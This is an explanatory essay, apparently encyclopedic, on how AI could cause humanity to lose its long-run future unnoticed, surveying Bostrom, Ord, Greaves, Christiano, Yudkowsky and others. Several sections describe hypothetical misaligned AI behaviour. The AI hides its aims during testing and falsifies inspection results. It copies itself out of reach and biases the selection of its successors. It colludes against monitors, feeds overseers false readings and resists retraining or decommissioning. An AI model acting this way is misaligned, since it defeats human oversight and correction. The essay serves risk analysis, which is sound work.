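# How humanity could lose its long-run future to AI without noticing

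## What does it mean to lose the long-run future without a catastrophe anyone notices?

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have described outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of almost all of its long-run future, while daily life goes on and nobody can point to a disaster. The long-run future here means everything that people and their descendants could still become, on Earth and beyond it. Writers have not settled on a name for this kind of loss, and they treat it piecemeal in work on existential risk, AI systems that hide their aims, the slow loss of human influence, and values or regimes that become permanent. The working term here is "unnoticed loss."

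Some decades from now, the citizens of a democracy could be living longer than their parents did and growing richer every year. They could still hold elections, with the losers leaving office, while AI systems did most of the work and did it well. But if those systems also decided what happened to every planet and star that anything from Earth will ever reach, and no vote or law could change those decisions any more, humanity would have lost its long-run future. Hardly anyone might have thought about this, and people would be puzzled if asked whether they had lived through a catastrophe.

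### Catastrophe as lost potential

Losing the long-run future can count as a catastrophe under a definition that depends little on how people feel at the time. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself. Extinction is the obvious example, but the definition also covers cases in which people survive and lose most of their potential for good. Bostrom compares this to a single person's life. A lifetime prison sentence is a terminal outcome, as death is, because it ends the chance of living the sort of life the person hoped for.

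In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what the future permanently lacks. There could be no humans, no civilisation, or an intact civilisation permanently stuck in a form with little or no value. Such a catastrophe need not cause immediate suffering. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then freezing the present state forever would qualify. He compares it to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer right away, but the damage to the rest of its life may already be irreversible. Michael Aird quotes the passage in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* and concludes that humanity could in theory lose its potential slowly, or without anyone noticing. He counts a loss as an existential catastrophe only if it destroys the vast majority of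 that potential, and puts smaller permanent losses in a different category.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives several reasons not to define the loss of the long-run future as extinction, even though extinction is easy to recognise. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so at most *premature* extinction could count. Humanity might also end because our descendants evolve into another species, which need not be bad. And a definition based on extinction leaves out a world government that oppresses everyone forever, or a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild.

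*Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, quotes the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group Bostrom founded at Oxford, as saying that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. It might be one if the machines' lives were far worse than ours. Greaves goes further and argues that even a takeover by an unfeeling AI after humans die out need not be a catastrophe if the AI then creates great numbers of beings who live well. An unnoticed loss therefore involves two claims: that people have permanently lost control, and that what happens instead is worth far less than what could have happened. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, and philosophers also dispute how much weight the lost future deserves.

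### How a loss can be real and unknown

"Potential" is a slippery word. Greaves considers taking it to mean the value of the best future that is still possible, and rejects the idea with an example. A global dictatorship takes over and has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing, which seems absurd. She prefers to work with expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Simplified, her test for whether an event C is an existential catastrophe is:

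V(now) − V(C) > α × [V(now) − V(extinction)]

Here V(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) is the expected value if C happens, and V(extinction) is the expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is large; Greaves suggests 90% and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose V(now) is 100, V(extinction) is 0, life under the dictatorship is worth nothing, and its fall would restore the full value of 100. If the dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, the takeover leaves an expected value of 1. The loss is 99, which exceeds the threshold of 90 even though the dictatorship might fall.

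The definition depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. If a loss only counts once people's own forecasts fall, a catastrophe can't be secret. Greaves tests the definition on a case she calls "Secret lock-in". Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a ruling power or a set of values, that can persist indefinitely once established. In her case, a dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance forms with good reason to hope. Powerful AI has in fact made the regime permanent, but only the inner circle knows, so everyone else may spend the rest of their lives expecting to be freed.

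Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and a later discovery of the lock-in would only be bad news about it. Ordinary conditional probability wrongly counts the discovery itself as a catastrophe, because learning of the lock-in would make the future look far worse. Greaves therefore recommends counterfactual imaging, which evaluates an event by what it would *bring about*, not by what it would merely be evidence for. Finding out that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery would not count as a catastrophe. An alternative is to use objective chances, since the chance of recovery can be close to zero whether or not anyone has evidence of it. Greaves leans towards imaging but does not claim to have settled the matter, and she concedes that a person could reasonably resist the intuition behind it.

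The people in Greaves's dictatorship know that something is wrong because they are suffering. They are mistaken only about how long it will last. The contented citizens of the democracy above have no such sign that anything is wrong, so their case is more extreme than hers, but the same reasoning applies to it.

### What there is to lose, and how AI comes into it

Much of what those citizens have lost is very far away. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. Bostrom notes that the reachable region is finite even if the universe is not, though it still contains billions of galaxies. Nobody uses any of it today, so losing it takes nothing from anyone's house or bank account, which is a large part of why people could fail to notice the loss.

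An AI is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. In an early example from Bostrom, people ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. That would be a sudden takeover, a rapid seizure of control that everyone would notice. In the quiet version, an equally misaligned AI has reason to keep people comfortable and unsuspecting while it secures the resources it wants.

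Humanity could lose its long-run future without anyone intending it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about, as reported crime is for safety. A police force rewarded for low crime figures can make the streets safer, or it can make crimes harder to report. If AI systems across the economy pursue proxies like this, the numbers can keep improving while the things they are meant to measure get worse. Meanwhile, the systems may replace people in the economy, culture and the state, with each replacement reducing human influence. This process is called gradual disempowerment. It becomes permanent if humans survive but can never regain influence over civilisation's course.

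### Bostrom's two classifications

Bostrom's 2002 paper describes four classes of existential risk and defines all but the first in terms of "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings whom technology has enhanced far beyond present humans. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, has four new classes and uses "technological maturity" instead, which roughly means economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable levels.

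| Class | What happens | Where an unnoticed loss fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bang (2002) | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | It does not fit |
| Crunch (2002) | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | AI keeps society near its present level, comfortably, and no posthuman civilisation arises |
| Shriek (2002) | Some posthumanity arises, in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | A misaligned AI quietly imposes its own aims on the future |
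| Whimper (2002) | A posthuman civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing we value is left | Competition and delegation erode human influence without anyone planning it |
| Human extinction (2013) | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | It does not fit |
| Permanent stagnation (2013) | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Progress levels off for good and people take this for stability |
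| Flawed realisation (2013) | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Mature technology exists, and almost none of it serves anything of value |
| Subsequent ruination (2013) | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently | People start out in charge of a mature civilisation and lose it by slow drift |

These categories do not always fit neatly. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, so the same mistake can fall into either class, depending on what the machine does next. Whether an AI civilisation counts as posthuman, or as humanity reaching maturity, is also partly a matter of choice. An unnoticed loss probably fits best under flawed realisation. Convergence Analysis singles out two kinds of catastrophe that could be very slow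 or go unrecognised: a subtype of flawed realisation in which a civilisation never puts its technology to good use, and the kind of stagnation in which progress levels off.

Bostrom describes a mechanism for the whimper. He considers a future economy of fast-copying machine intelligences in which some agents, whom he calls "hobbyists", spend part of their resources on things like play, which they value but which bring no economic return. They fall behind agents that spend everything on growth. If property rights are enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep all they own, but their share of the total shrinks. Otherwise, their more efficient competitors eventually drive them extinct.

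Some invented figures show how such a decline might feel to the people living through it. Suppose people and machines each start with half of all wealth, and people's wealth grows at 2% a year while the machines' grows at 5%. After two centuries, people own more than fifty times what they started with, but only about 0.3% of the total. Bostrom counts this kind of decline as an existential catastrophe only if the potential lost to the faster-growing agents is great enough, which again depends on whether those agents do anything worthwhile with their share.

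### Three things that can be gradual

People who disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would be gradual may be talking about different things. One is the growth of AI capability. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could last months or decades. Bostrom sketches a fast version in which the first runaway mind is an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer. Each enhancement makes it better at finding further ones, and it may reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else's intelligence stays the same. A second is how quickly people lose the power to reverse what AI systems do. The third is visible change, which would be abrupt if there were a coup, an attack or a jump in economic growth.

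An AI's capabilities, control over it, and its visible effects on the world can change at different speeds. Suppose a company improves its AI in small steps for fifteen years, until the system runs the company's data centres and trains its own successors. One night it finds a flaw in the tools that engineers use to inspect and retrain it. Within four hours it has falsified the inspection results, passed its aims on to every future version, and placed copies of itself on machines that the company cannot reach. The engineers have lost control of the system, but in the morning their checks show no problems, the trains run and the stock exchange opens as usual.

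The example leaves open whether an AI could do this, but it shows that a slow takeoff would not guarantee a slow or visible loss of control. Nor would it guarantee a warning shot, meaning a limited, widely visible failure that alerts people before an irreversible one. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because no one gets to learn from the error. If the loss went unnoticed, people would not know there had been an error.

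Such scenarios may also strike people as far-fetched because they lack drama. Bostrom suspected that people have a "good-story bias". If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate dramatic futures and underrate boring ones, including a loss that nobody notices. This is a reason to distrust a gut feeling that such a loss could not happen, but it is not evidence that it will.

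### When it happens, when it bites, when anyone knows

An unnoticed loss has three dates: when it becomes irreversible, when it takes effect, and when people notice. An invented timeline separates them.

- **2036.** Governments hand a group of AI systems the planning of space industry and the design of their own successors. Human auditors can still inspect the systems and replace them.
- **2041.** After five years of clean reports, the last audit team disbands. The systems' aims differ from those in their founding charter, and from now on nobody is able to find this out in time or do anything about it. The loss is irreversible.
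- **2070.** Incomes have doubled since the audits stopped, and voters have thrown out several governments. The first self-copying probes leave the solar system and begin to claim other stars for the systems' own purposes. The loss takes effect.
- **2130.** A historian compares the probes' instructions with the charter and works out what happened. People notice.

The catastrophe in this story happened in 2041. Ord dates delayed catastrophes the same way. When he estimates the risk from climate change over the next hundred years, he means the chance that we pass the point of no return in that time, even if the worst effects come later. Greaves's reasoning about secret lock-in likewise implies that the historian's discovery is evidence of a catastrophe, not a second one. But by 2130 everyone already knows about the loss, so supposing it again doesn't lower anyone's expectations. Greaves compares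 this problem to a known puzzle about old evidence in the philosophy of science. To judge how bad 2041 was, the historian has to use the probabilities that held before the catastrophe.

In a real case, the chance of recovery might slide from 80% to 20% to 1% over a decade, with no single year in which it vanished. The dates could also be closer together. The auditors could have replaced the systems if someone had found the mismatch in 2039. If it had been found in 2055, people would have known about the loss fifteen years before the probes left but been unable to stop them. Bostrom made a similar point about whimpers, which may take a very long time to play out even though near-term choices settle whether they happen. He thought the only feasible way to avoid the outcome may be to prevent a race to colonise space from starting.

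## How could an AI take the long-run future and hide it?

In the invented timeline above, a group of AI systems passed five years of audits with aims that nobody had given them, and they never had to fight anyone. To do this, an AI would have to behave well for as long as people could correct it, and become so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. It would also have to influence how people built its successors and what people could learn about those successors. Finally, it would have to secure the resources that matter over very long times without launching an attack that exposed it. The later steps are much more speculative than the earlier ones, and the last depends on machines that nobody knows how to build.

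### Good behaviour as a strategy

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI takeover in phases. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself and has become far more intelligent than people, it enters a covert preparation phase. It plans how to achieve its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from its programmers, who could otherwise shut it down. The overt implementation phase begins when the AI is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. Bostrom calls the switch a treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak stops without warning once it is strong enough to win.

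If he is right, developers can learn very little about an AI's aims from its good behaviour. Suppose they keep a new AI in a sealed test environment and will release it only if it behaves well. An AI that shares their aims will behave well, and so will one that has other aims and understands the test. The two may act alike for years even after release, because money, computing power and people's trust are useful for almost any goal.

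Suppose, for illustration, that the developers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the AI is hiding something. If a deceptive AI and a well-meaning one are both certain to pass a test, a pass leaves that estimate at 10%. If the deceptive AI always passes but the well-meaning one sometimes blunders and passes only 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate to 11%. This assumes that the AI can recognise the test and that the testers see only its behaviour. A tool that could read the AI's aims from its internal workings would change the calculation.

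Bostrom's story starts with an AI that already has aims of its own. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, explains in *What failure looks like* (2019) how ordinary training might produce one. Part I of his essay concerns AI that pursues measurable targets and may deceive people to hit them, but does not seek influence. In Part II, he points out that training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these may involve seeking influence, for its own sake or for some other end. An influence-seeking system that understands the world well enough will also score well in order to be deployed and trusted, so its scores will give no grounds for removing it during training.

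Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. One reason for worry is that influence is useful for a great many goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. A reason for comfort is that training changes a system little by little, so it may pick up roughly the right aims before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if its grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect by then, a nudge towards seeking influence could improve its score as much as a nudge towards the right goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. The whole case for the deliberate route depends on these informed guesses.

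### Becoming hard to remove

Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to gain influence at first mostly by being helpful and looking harmless. They might sell services that earn money for themselves and their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that officials consult them more often. People would have good reason to welcome this help. But if they give more responsibility to whichever systems seem nice and straightforward, the best way for a system to get responsibility is to appear that way.

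In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a much slower process. He argues that an AI that does not age has little reason to hurry. It could gradually shift policy and work its way into power grids, finance, health care and government until people could not manage without it. By the time it wanted to dominate openly, human resistance would be negligible.

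Waiting is risky for the AI too. Although it doesn't age, its developer may replace it within months, and a rival company may build a stronger system with different goals. An AI that waits therefore needs to influence the systems that come after it so that they pursue its aims.

Christiano argues that an AI might get the chance to do this because "immune systems", his term for any attempts to find and suppress influence-seeking, work only while the searcher understands more than the system it is searching for. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems have to do the searching. Those systems are trained in the same kind of way, so they may seek influence too, and a clever enough influence-seeker might turn them to its own use.

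In a company where AI does most of the research, one system might grade the candidates for the next model and draft the summary that managers read. Several candidates might score about equally well. If the system always preferred the one whose aims were closest to its own, the managers would see rising scores and nothing odd.

Taking the long-run future in secret is harder than it sounds, because a misaligned AI would have an alignment problem of its own. If its developers could not reliably give it the aims they wanted, it may not be able to reliably give its own aims to a successor, at least until it understands AI far better than they do. People will also probably have many AI systems from different developers, and one with different aims might expose another. A hidden takeover therefore needs one system far more capable than the rest, several that collude, or several similar enough to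 share the same aims. Training them in similar ways could have this result, but that is a large further assumption.

### False readings

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Some writers on AI risk think Stuxnet is a better model for an AI takeover than Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that starts a nuclear war.

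In one scenario, a company relies on an AI adviser that its managers don't really understand. The adviser keeps the company ahead of its competitors, so the managers keep it secret. Any firm that gets frightened and shuts down its own adviser falls behind. The adviser then gains control of the competitors' AI systems, but each competitor still believes it controls its own. The great powers automate their economies and armies because each is afraid of being last. Eventually, even the experts who monitor the automated world see false information. This could happen over twenty years, without any sudden leap in what AI can do.

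In the usual story, the AI already runs the economy and decides what people see by the time it kills everyone, so killing them adds little to its control.

Stuxnet is a weak precedent for deceiving the whole world. It faked the readings at one plant for a limited time, the centrifuges still broke, and people found the worm. A worldwide deception would have to be consistent with satellite data, bank records and what people see for themselves. It would be easiest to keep up about things people can observe only through instruments, such as the inner workings of an AI or events around another star, and hardest about things they check every day, such as the price of bread. Humanity may still fail to notice the loss of its long-run future, because the AI would need to lie only about its own aims and what its machines were doing far from Earth. Hospitals could work and growth figures could be accurate.

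Often an AI would not have to lie to hide what it was doing. A request for more computing power, or for a bigger role in checking other systems, usually has an innocent explanation, and someone who raises the alarm each time will look hysterical. *more thoughts on the human agi war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts a similar scenario, in which an AI makes slow, secret moves that never trigger a collective alarm. The post adds that people move first and can make several moves before any such AI can respond.

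### Would a weaker AI give the game away?

If AI systems gradually get better at hiding, people might catch a clumsy one before a perfect one appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, doesn't think people can count on this. He made an argument about concealment in a 2021 debate with Christiano over how abruptly AI would change the world.

Perhaps just two hours before any AI can hide its acts completely, he says, there will be one that can hide only 95% of their meaning. That AI will take no action on its own initiative, to avoid getting caught. An AI that can hide everything will strike, so behaviour will change suddenly even though the ability to hide improves smoothly.

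In a simple model, a small improvement in an AI's ability to hide each step of a takeover can greatly raise its chance of hiding the whole thing. If a takeover needs 50 secret steps and discovery at any one of them ends it, an AI with a 95% chance of hiding each step has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of hiding them all. With a 99.9% chance per step, its overall chance is about 95%. Yudkowsky's own 95% figure is the share of meaning that the AI can hide, not its chance of hiding a step, but it could create the same kind of threshold.

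Whether 8% really is hopeless depends on what the AI expects from waiting. Let *q* be its chance of success if it acts now and *w* its chance of eventual success if it waits. If getting caught is no worse for it than never acting, it should act now whenever

q > w

An AI that expects to become more capable and to stay in place might put *w* at 60%, so it will not act when *q* is 8%. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it next month and erase its current aims might put *w* at 1%. For that AI, an 8% chance is worth taking, and it will usually get caught.

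Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to get a partial warning, but this requires an AI that can safely wait and knows how well it can hide. An AI that wrongly thinks it can hide everything will act too soon and give people that warning. These may be small worries if a single system develops very fast. But with thousands of systems of uneven ability, some overconfident and others about to lose their aims in retraining, it seems unlikely that none would give a warning.

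Yudkowsky does expect some early signs. He thinks that before an AI understands the whole situation, a less capable one will understand part of it and avoid some of the things its operators would object to. He expects the operators to be mostly pleased that it has learned what they consider bad. They would then have evidence but misread it, which in practice may be as bad as having none.

In the debate, Christiano mainly argues that progress will be smooth. He expects AI to become steadily more useful and, once it has caught up with people, to take something like a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. The pace of progress affects how much the argument about concealment matters, though it doesn't directly answer it. Researchers could learn nothing from a stage of partial concealment that lasted two hours, but if it lasted two years they would have time to look for evidence, even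 if all the AI systems of that period were concealing things.

Christiano comes closer to a reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Experimenters can set up cases in which an AI has a motive to deceive and see what it does, rather than wait for it to misbehave on its own.

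His own story from 2019 includes many early failures. An automated company runs off with the money, or an automated police system starts seizing resources to stop people from decommissioning it. People broadly understand what is happening, but they can't tell how large the danger is, and fixing it is expensive. He thinks they may do nothing until they get a clear warning shot. And if they are good at stamping out small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one. That would leave people nearly as unprepared as in Yudkowsky's version, even though the AI systems had misbehaved openly.

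### When can an AI skip the open phase?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI strikes once it can hide everything, and he expects economic growth to stay on trend until everyone suddenly dies. People would get no warning, but the loss would hardly go unnoticed. For it to go unnoticed, the AI would have to keep hiding after it no longer needed to.

Christiano's main version of Part II also ends visibly. At some point, society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction".

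He then describes how people could reach a similar end without an overt catastrophe. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies become more automated, leaders may one day discover that they hold their authority in name only. Military leaders might issue an order and find that the system ignores it. They might panic and try to respond, but they would have to act through the same automated systems, and by then it may be too late. Christiano says that similar "bloodless revolutions" are possible if the AI systems operate legally, or through manipulation and deception.

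In the military example, the leaders notice because what they want conflicts with the system's aims. An AI whose aims seldom conflict with human wishes could go for a very long time without refusing an order. If it aimed to control distant galaxies, it could still carry out every order about borders, pensions and train timetables. Leaders would discover this aim only if they gave an order about the galaxies, which few of them would think of doing.

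This suggests that an AI could skip Bostrom's overt phase if it had no need to act openly and would lose little by continuing to hide. Acting openly could help it take resources that people hold or stop people from interfering. But it doesn't need to take resources by force if it can reach its goals with ones nobody is using, and it doesn't need to disarm people who can't interfere or who suspect nothing. An AI that wants the cosmic endowment would probably lose little by hiding, because leaving Earth to people would give up only a tiny fraction of it, and the reachable region shrinks so slowly that a few decades of delay would forfeit almost nothing.

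By the same reasoning, the open phase could come back if the AI wanted something on Earth itself, if another AI was about to become a serious rival, or if an investigator was getting close. Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want, so nobody can say how often these conditions would hold. Whether an AI this powerful would leave people alive at all is a separate dispute.

### Claiming space without disturbing Earth

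The quiet route makes sense for an AI only if most of what it could want is in space and it can get there. The best-known calculation of how far a civilisation could spread is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg, who were studying why nobody has seen any aliens. They set out to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies, and could start colonising every reachable galaxy with very little of its resources.

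They assume that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, including building machines that copy themselves. They also assume that people can automate any task they can perform. They consider self-copying machines and AI plausible over the next few millennia, so a story in which an AI has self-copying machines within decades assumes much faster progress.

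Their plan starts on Mercury, where one square kilometre of solar panels powers a mine. The mine's output becomes solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, which send back power for more mining. They assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, half of the planet is usable, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Because the growth is exponential, Mercury is gone in about 31 years, with most of it disappearing in the last four. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud that captures most of the Sun's light.

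The swarm powers fixed launchers, which fire probes straight at their target galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, which can build copies of itself and other equipment from local material. In the cases below, the probe also carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Faster probes can reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe carries the more distant ones away too fast for a slow probe to catch.

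| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Farthest target, at its present distance | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, using the whole swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
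| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The title comes from the fusion case. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second, or about 8.2 × 10^30 joules in six hours. The swarm captures a third of that, and the launchers turn half of this energy into motion, which leaves 1.37 × 10^30 joules. That is enough to send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, at about 9 × 10^20 joules per probe.

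Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that small changes in the efficiency of the rockets, or in the amount of dust between galaxies, would enormously increase the energy needed. If there were ten times as much coarse dust, even getting beyond our own small group of galaxies would be difficult. The figures in the table also assume a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including the AI. They argue that such a small machine is plausible because an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large structure from the materials around it. As an upper limit, they use a 500-tonne design from 1980. With that replicator, the launches would take 11,400 years of the swarm's entire output instead of six hours. That is still short compared with the age of the universe, but an AI could hardly pass it off as a brief interruption.

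They also write that "discreetly grabbing the cosmos would only be slightly harder than blatantly doing so". They mean aliens hiding from us, though, and it is much easier to hide a project from observers in another galaxy than from people in the same solar system. The swarm could leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off, but people would still notice the construction. Anyone on Earth with a small telescope could see that Mercury was missing.

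An AI could send a swarm of probes to the stars in full public view and hide only their purpose. People might vote for the project and cheer the launches, believing that the probes would serve human goals. The AI would then need to falsify only the probes' instructions, which few people could read anyway.

An AI could also start by sending a small probe to a nearby star. If we apply Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation to a slower trip, at 10% of light speed, a 30-gram replicator with a fusion rocket would need a launch mass of roughly 100 grams. Their launcher would use about 9 × 10^13 joules to send it, which a large power station produces in a day. The probe would reach the nearest stars in a little over forty years and could begin mining there, far from any human inspector. A 500-tonne replicator making the same trip would need more than two years of the world's present energy use,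 and someone would notice. Whether a launch could be kept secret therefore depends heavily on how small a self-copying factory can be. Nobody has built one of any size, and a fusion rocket this small may not be possible at all.

If the probes did get away, the AI would not have to do anything conspicuous with the places they reached. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a civilisation that has no use for the universe but wants to keep others from taking it. It could station hidden "police probes" throughout the reachable galaxies to prevent any change that their makers had not authorised. With good enough backups, the probes might remain in place indefinitely. People on Earth could keep seeing an apparently empty sky, and might not learn that it was already controlled until they tried to settle somewhere.

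## How could control slip away when no AI is hiding anything?

People could also lose their long-run future to AI systems that have no secret long-term aims and do roughly what their owners ask. This could happen because some goals are much easier to give a machine than others, and because people may lose their bargaining power once nobody needs their work.

### Getting what we can measure

A political campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Nobody can quickly measure whether that help succeeded, so trial and error won't work. Someone has to understand what Bob cares about and how Alice's policies would affect it.

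Christiano uses this contrast in Part I of *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expects it to help far more with winning Bob's vote than with informing him. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and he thinks AI will push them much further in that direction, until human ideas about the future have little effect on where society goes.

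| Who | What AI helps them do at first | Where Christiano thinks it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Make a profit by giving customers what they want | They manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Investors | Earn money and use it to change the world | Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect |
| Police forces | Reduce complaints and make people feel safer | They hide their failures and intimidate people who complain |
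| Legislators | Pass laws that seem to solve real problems | They tell convincing stories, and the public can no longer see the problems |

For a while, people can catch these failures and choose better measures. If the police have made crimes harder to report, a city can switch to an anonymous survey. The police force's AI might then find that residents feel safer when they hear less about crime, so the force stops announcing burglaries. Each fix requires someone to understand how the last measure failed. Christiano expects this work to become too hard for people, who will have to rely on machines to choose measures by trial and error too. Someone would then have to choose a way to judge those measures.

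Many people may sense that something has gone wrong, and populist movements may demand reform without knowing what to change. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano adds that "appear to be prosperous" is one of the easily measured goals. Voters judging how things are going would look at figures such as growth and reported satisfaction, which AI would be good at improving.

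Christiano thinks people really will get richer for a while, and that well-informed people will disagree about whether the situation is good or bad. The loss of control will look a lot like corporate lobbying, which is already familiar. Someone could reasonably ask whether the purposes AI systems serve are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone badly wrong.

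This is a forecast with no data behind it, and it assumes that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. If they could build an AI that reliably tried to inform Bob, much of the argument would fail. In the later stages, AI systems do deceive people, but only to improve their scores.

### Why institutions have served people so far

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions. They say economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. In their view, the more important reason is that none of these systems can work without people.

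Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money. She can pay them because she also does work that somebody wants. If AI did all this work more cheaply, including hers, she would need another source of income, or nobody would have much reason to sell her coffee.

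This kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The lack of examples is also a problem for the argument, because no past case can show how institutions would behave if they didn't need people. Governments have seized property and committed genocide even while they depended on human workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this dependence at least set a limit, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

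### What happens when AI can do the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may be able to do those other tasks too. Companies can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Expectations can speed up the replacement of workers. If students think AI will soon read X-rays better than doctors, fewer of them will train as radiologists, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will buy the AI.

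People might not get much warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone who judged the danger by their pay could feel reassured for most of the transition.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but lose their influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. People would notice if they couldn't afford food, so only relative disempowerment could go unnoticed. GDP would grow quickly, and people might live well on dividends or a state income, while almost all economic activity could go into building computers and running calculations that have nothing to do with human wishes.

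Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that shows how this might happen. Companies automate their internal decisions to work faster. They then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually the companies form a closed loop, which Critch and Russell call a "production web", and have no commercial reason left to look after people.

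Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Harmful ideas can spread, but an idea that destroys the community that holds it tends to disappear with it. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and respond to them, an idea could survive without being good for anyone. AI could also invent and test ideas much faster, which would leave people less time to learn which ones to distrust.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and manipulative. Users shared the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting could make even another company's model behave like Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it. The example is modest, since the harm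 was small, people did most of the sharing out of fascination with Sydney, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behavior.

Human culture could also thrive while becoming less important. The paper compares this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. If the same happened to human culture as a whole, people might make more music than ever but have little influence on what most minds in the world thought about.

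States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the offices and courts. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats them or their families too badly risks a coup. Even dictatorships have had reason to invest in their people. Kulveit and colleagues think such investment, in education and the rule of law, helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

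An AI-run state could have better public services and less crime and petty corruption than today's states. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Police systems that can predict a riot can also predict a peaceful protest, and a government could prevent both. Citizens might not see this as a loss of power, especially if they didn't want to protest.

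Governments and companies would have strong reasons to take this path even if they disliked the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes the political scientist MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### A state that lives on AI profits

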